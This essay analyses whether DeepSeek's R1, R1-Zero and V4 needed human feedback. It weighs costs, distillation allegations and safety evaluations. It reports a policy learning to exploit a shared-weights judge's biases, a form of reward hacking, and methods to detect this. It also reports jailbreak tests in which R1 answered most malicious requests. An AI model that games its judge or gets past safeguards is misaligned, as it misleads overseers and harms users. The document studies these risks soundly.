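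$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon,$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $B$ the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ random error. With a frozen judge, the policy can only search for answers with a high $B$. With shared weights, an update that changes how the model writes may also change what it likes to read, so $B$ can grow for the policy's own habits. General leniency would do no harm, since adding 0.2 to every reward in a group leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The danger is leniency towards one kind of answer. DeepSeek's training of the judge should counteract this where there are human annotations to correct it, and a minimal set will leave many kinds of answer uncovered. Shan and Shao warn of similar feedback loops when rubrics and policies change together, but DeepSeek reports no test for them.

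A developer can look for the problem by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the policy's answers during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps and checks whether the gap between the two judges' scores widens, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The check has to continue for the whole run. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies against reasoning judges, the scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, probably because the policies had found a strategy that worked. A developer whose own model is among the strongest may have no better judge available and would then need human judges. Goel and colleagues trained their planner without human labels, but their study with experts took 225 hours.

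## Is human feedback too costly or unnecessary for some developers?

DeepSeek says it needed only a small set of human annotations for V4. When it released R1 and R1-Zero fifteen months earlier, several commentators had gone further and suggested that some models could do without human input. Most of them were thinking of R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained only on rewards that software could compute, but they disagreed about which kind of human input it had made unnecessary.

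### Fine-tuning or feedback

*An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), by the foundation ARC Prize, argued that R1-Zero "removes the human bottleneck", meaning SFT on reasoning that human experts had labeled. It doesn't discuss preference labels. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's test of how well a system adapts to unfamiliar problems, R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%, so SFT seemed to have added little. Two similar low scores are weak evidence for that, though the two models also did about equally well on the AIME mathematics competition. ARC Prize concluded that SFT isn't necessary for accurate, legible reasoning in "domains with strong verification", but is necessary for reasoning across many domains.

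Ben Thompson had made the claim about feedback itself two days earlier in the newsletter Stratechery, writing that R1-Zero "drops the HF part" of RLHF. But in the same article he credited RLHF with turning GPT-3 into ChatGPT and explained that people guide a model through choices where the reward isn't obvious.

Supporters of the R1-Zero approach also argued that hiring annotators is expensive and slow, while software can check millions of answers cheaply. More cautious commentators limited the claim to logical tasks and noted that R1 had returned to preference training in its last stage.

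R1-Zero was trained without SFT or human feedback, so its results can't show what either would have contributed alone. R1 is better evidence, because its first round of SFT improved instruction-following the most, and its preference rewards were probably the main reason its chat scores rose at the end. A developer who assumes that feedback is unnecessary because SFT is could therefore drop the wrong stage.

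R1-Zero also drew on human work. In a sceptical reply, *On DeepSeek's r1*, thezvi argued that the basic problem-solving strategies appeared throughout the model's original training data.

### The argument and its price tag

Put together, these claims make an argument with three premises:

1. Human preference labels are expensive.
2. A model doesn't need them for tasks where software can check the answer.
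3. A developer who sells reasoning, or who releases open weights for others to build on, can leave out whatever else the labels would have taught.

If all three are true, such a developer can do without human feedback.

Whether labels are expensive depends on how many people will use the model. Lambert estimated that Llama 2's comparisons cost about $8 million. That would be less than two cents per person for the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, but $800 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers.

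A small developer can use cheap labels from a model instead of human labels, as DeepSeek did for R1. The price of human labels is a good reason to buy fewer of them, but not to give up training on preferences.

Whether the other two premises are true depends on what the developer is making. They are most plausible for a mathematics model and least plausible for a public chatbot. For a company that adapts somebody else's open model, they hold only under certain conditions.

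### A mathematics model

A developer training a model to solve mathematics problems can check the final answers with software, and preference labels would do little to make them more accurate. R1-Zero, which was trained without such labels, did better than R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power, rather than large-scale human annotation.

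Leaving out the other stages may make the model more expensive to run, though. In ARC Prize's tests, R1-Zero wrote an average of 11,000 tokens per task at a cost of $0.11, while R1 wrote 6,000 at a cost of $0.06. At a saving of $0.05 per task, R1's $82,000 training run would pay for itself after about 1.6 million tasks. R1 differed from R1-Zero in several ways, so its shorter answers may have little to do with preferences.

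Training on verifiable rewards can also have side effects that mathematics scores don't measure. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reviews evidence that models trained this way can become worse at following instructions, especially in long answers, and more confident when they are wrong. One reasoning model with 32 billion parameters answered 17.1% of a shared set of questions correctly, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points, so it was usually far too confident.

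A developer may not need people's preferences to fix this. The paper recommends adding a reward for following instructions or the required format, or at least testing for it separately. Software can check whether an answer has the right format or stays under a word limit.

An automatic answer checker can't check whether a student would understand the explanation. A company whose model passes answers to another program can ignore that problem, but a company that sells a mathematics tutor needs judgments of its explanations, even if it needs only a few hundred and a model supplies most of them.

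### A public chatbot

Software can't check the answers to most of what people ask a chatbot. DeepSeek, which runs a public chatbot, used preference data to train R1 on such requests. The prompts for its preference pairs came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data.

Developers can turn some preferences into rules that software can check. *AlphaAlign* (2025) does this for safety. The model first reasons about whether a request is safe and then answers, earning a reward of 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other answer. The researchers needed no written examples of safety reasoning. But a model that received this reward on every prompt would learn to refuse everything, so somebody has to decide which prompts the model should refuse.

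Refusing isn't always the best response to a risky question. In DeepSeek's own safety tests, a refusal ranks above an unsafe answer but below a relevant answer that warns the user of the risks. A rule can easily detect a refusal, but telling whether a warning is good takes judgment.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on examples of safe answers is another cheap option, but it may not work well for reasoning models. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that SFT improved safety unreliably, damaged reasoning and worked poorly on some models, while reinforcement learning improved both safety and reasoning. The reinforcement learning relied on existing reward models, whose biases could affect the results. A chatbot developer can therefore avoid buying labels by using someone else's reward model, but this still depends on judgments somebody made earlier.

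Chinese law also limits what a chatbot developer can leave out. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied to services for the public in mainland China since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and take steps to prevent discrimination. If a model produces illegal content, they must stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

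A provider could meet these requirements without RLHF by using filters, SFT or some other kind of reward. If it uses human labelers, however, the Measures require clear labeling rules, training for the labelers and spot checks of their work, which add to the cost of each label. The Measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese developer of a specialized internal tool has more freedom than one with a public chatbot.

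DeepSeek handles some of these duties outside the model. Its chatbot service has a filter that checks answers against 11 standards, including compliance with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". A company can change a filter like this overnight when the rules change, which it can't do with a trained model.

### An adapted open model

A company that adapts an open model usually starts with one that has already been through preference training. The original developer has paid for that training, so the company mainly needs to avoid undoing it.

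In tests, one of DeepSeek's smaller models was less safe than the model it was built from. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model with safety training, on examples of R1's reasoning. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. On a set of 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies, the share of safe responses fell from 52.9% to 46.0% after fine-tuning. It also fell on three tests of cybersecurity misuse, in one case from 70.4% to 43.2%. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning weakened Llama's safety training.

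Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may do less harm to a model's safety. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that training with verifiable rewards improved models' reasoning without making them less safe. A developer adapting a model to a checkable task may therefore need no new human feedback. The original model must already be safe enough, though, because verifiable rewards for mathematics can't add missing safeguards.

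If tests show that the adapted model has become worse, fixing it may be fairly cheap. Ten thousand new comparisons would cost $6,700 at $0.67 each, or under $100 if a model labels them. A small company may find it harder to build the tests than to pay for the labels.

Releasing open weights also passes work on to the companies that use them. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 as a service add a filter like its own. This is reasonable advice, but it means every company using the weights has to build and run a filter that DeepSeek left out of the download. If a hundred companies do this, the total cost could easily be higher than if DeepSeek had made the model itself safer.

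### Feedback that other companies paid for

Critics of the argument say that a developer who skips human feedback may be relying on feedback that another developer collected. Developers who adapt Llama do this with Meta's permission. Those who train on a commercial model's answers or judgments also benefit from the feedback used to train it, sometimes without the owner's permission.

Some of this happens by accident. The training data for R1's base model included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model may have picked up knowledge from these answers indirectly, but says it didn't deliberately include any such text in the final phase of pretraining. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records the same statement.

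DeepSeek hasn't measured how much OpenAI's answers helped. But R1-Zero started from the same base model and handled general requests poorly, so whatever the base model had learned from them wasn't enough to make a good chatbot without further training.

Deliberately training one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation, could help much more. Ben Thompson of Stratechery wrote in January 2025 that it would be "odd" if DeepSeek hadn't done this with OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, though he admitted that nobody knew for certain. He argued that the leading companies pay the whole cost of advancing the technology while everyone else benefits for free.

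A year later, Anthropic made a more specific allegation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 of these, about 1%, to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against rubrics, so that it in effect served as "a reward model for reinforcement learning". Others asked for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics.

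Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, payment patterns and other account data, and traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Its post describes this evidence without publishing the records and includes no response from the companies. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with all three companies and argues in the same post that the alleged copying strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. It accepts that distillation is a legitimate method in general and says many companies use it on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation in Fortune, placed it in a long-running debate about where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

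Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show that DeepSeek saved much money on labels. If all 150,000 exchanges had been grading tasks, human labels for them would have cost about $100,000 at $0.67 each. Anthropic doesn't say how many were grading tasks or which DeepSeek model they helped to train. The grades might still have been worth far more than the same number of human labels, because Claude is a much stronger judge than a hurried rater. They would also make it harder to interpret DeepSeek's statement that V4 needed few human annotations, because human judgments helped shape Claude.

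A developer saves money by relying on human feedback that another company has already collected. Not every developer can do this, because someone has to collect new judgments as models and users change. The developer also adopts the other company's idea of a good answer, which may suit its own users poorly.

Customers may also pay for some of the training. ARC Prize expected developers to train on the reasoning that their models produce for paying users, once software has confirmed that the answer is right. This would give the companies with the most customers a growing advantage over small developers, who were expected to benefit most from cheap training.

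### How safe is R1?

The other way to shift the cost is to release a less safe model and leave users to deal with the results. DeepSeek rates R1 without its filter as moderately safe, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It tested the models on 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and used a newer version of GPT-4o to judge the answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with DeepSeek's filter |
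|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | – |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | – |

The filter made R1 much safer but raised the share of unanswered questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. The figures for other companies' models reflect any filters those companies use, so comparing them with R1's doesn't isolate the effect of training methods.

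Without the filter, R1 also averaged 85.9 on six public safety tests, compared with 92.2 for GPT-4o. Nearly all of the difference came from one test, where DeepSeek says R1 did badly on copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. On the other five, both models averaged 96.1. A safety score can therefore depend heavily on whether the test counts reproducing song lyrics as unsafe.

The US government was more critical in NIST's September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the Commerce Department, tested the models using a common technique for getting around safeguards. An updated version of R1 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

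The announcement is openly political, calling DeepSeek's models "adversary AI" and quoting the Commerce Secretary's declaration that American AI dominates. But DeepSeek's own results under similar conditions were almost as bad. When its researchers tried to get around the original R1's safeguards, 85.9% of the answers were unsafe without the filter and 4.3% with it. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) notes that CAISI ran the downloaded weights and not DeepSeek's own service, so its tests didn't include the filter. The two sets of results largely agree, and DeepSeek's "moderate" rating fits R1 only when users don't try to trick it.

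Zhou and colleagues, who work at two Californian universities and the technology company Cisco, found mixed results. The table gives the share of safe responses in their tests.

| Model | Rules and policies | Average of this and three cybersecurity tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 70.1% | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.9% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | 46.0% | 28% |
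| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | 34% |

On the broad test, R1 was about as safe as Llama 3.3 and safer than V3, whereas V3 was safer than R1 in DeepSeek's own results. On average, R1 did worse than both because of the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's o3-mini did far better than all the open models. Arrieta and Ugarte (2025), in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, found a similar gap, although they tested DeepSeek's fine-tuned Llama model instead of R1 itself. That model gave unsafe responses to 12% of 1,260 test prompts, compared with 1.2% for o3-mini.

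Developers used DeepSeek's models despite their weak safety results. NIST reported that downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. This supports the third premise as a description of the market, because a developer can evidently leave safety work unfinished and still find plenty of users. But the work is no less necessary, since the people harmed by a model are often not the ones who chose it.

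### Whether missing feedback is to blame

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms", SecurityWeek reported. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) attributes R1's unsafe answers to a lack of extensive safety training, and also raises the question of whether training a model to reason makes it less safe. Zhou and colleagues also suspect too little safety training. None of the three tested these explanations by training a model differently.

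R1 is a poor example of a model trained without human feedback, because DeepSeek trained it against reward models for both safety and helpfulness. R1-Zero had no human feedback, but these evaluations don't include it. Safety results from just before R1's final 400 training steps would have shown what the preference rewards contributed, but DeepSeek doesn't report any.

The available comparisons can't fill this gap, because none of their results can be traced to a lack of human feedback. R1 and o3-mini come from different companies and differ in almost every part of their training. R1 and V3 share a base model, but tests give conflicting results on which is safer. The two Llama models make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in DeepSeek's fine-tuning, but they show what happens when a model loses some of its safety training, not when it never had any.

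Some evidence even suggests that a model can be fairly safe without human labels on its answers. The safest model in the university tests, o3-mini, belongs to OpenAI's o-series, whose safety training relies on people more to write rules than to label answers. OpenAI put a lot of work into that training, and that effort may matter more than whether a person or a model supplied the labels.

Later Chinese models also suggest that open-weight models don't have to be as easy to misuse as R1. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open Chinese model resisted attacks better than the other Chinese open models CAISI had tested, though it still answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models did. CAISI doesn't describe how Z.ai trained it, so the improvement can't be credited to human feedback either. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek-V4 reported on capability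 and cost but not safety, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek's newer method has made its models safer than R1.

CAISI adds that anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. Safety training is less valuable in an open release because it won't stop a determined attacker. But an ordinary company that builds a product on the model has no reason to remove the safeguards, and its customers get only the protection that the original developer or the company provides.
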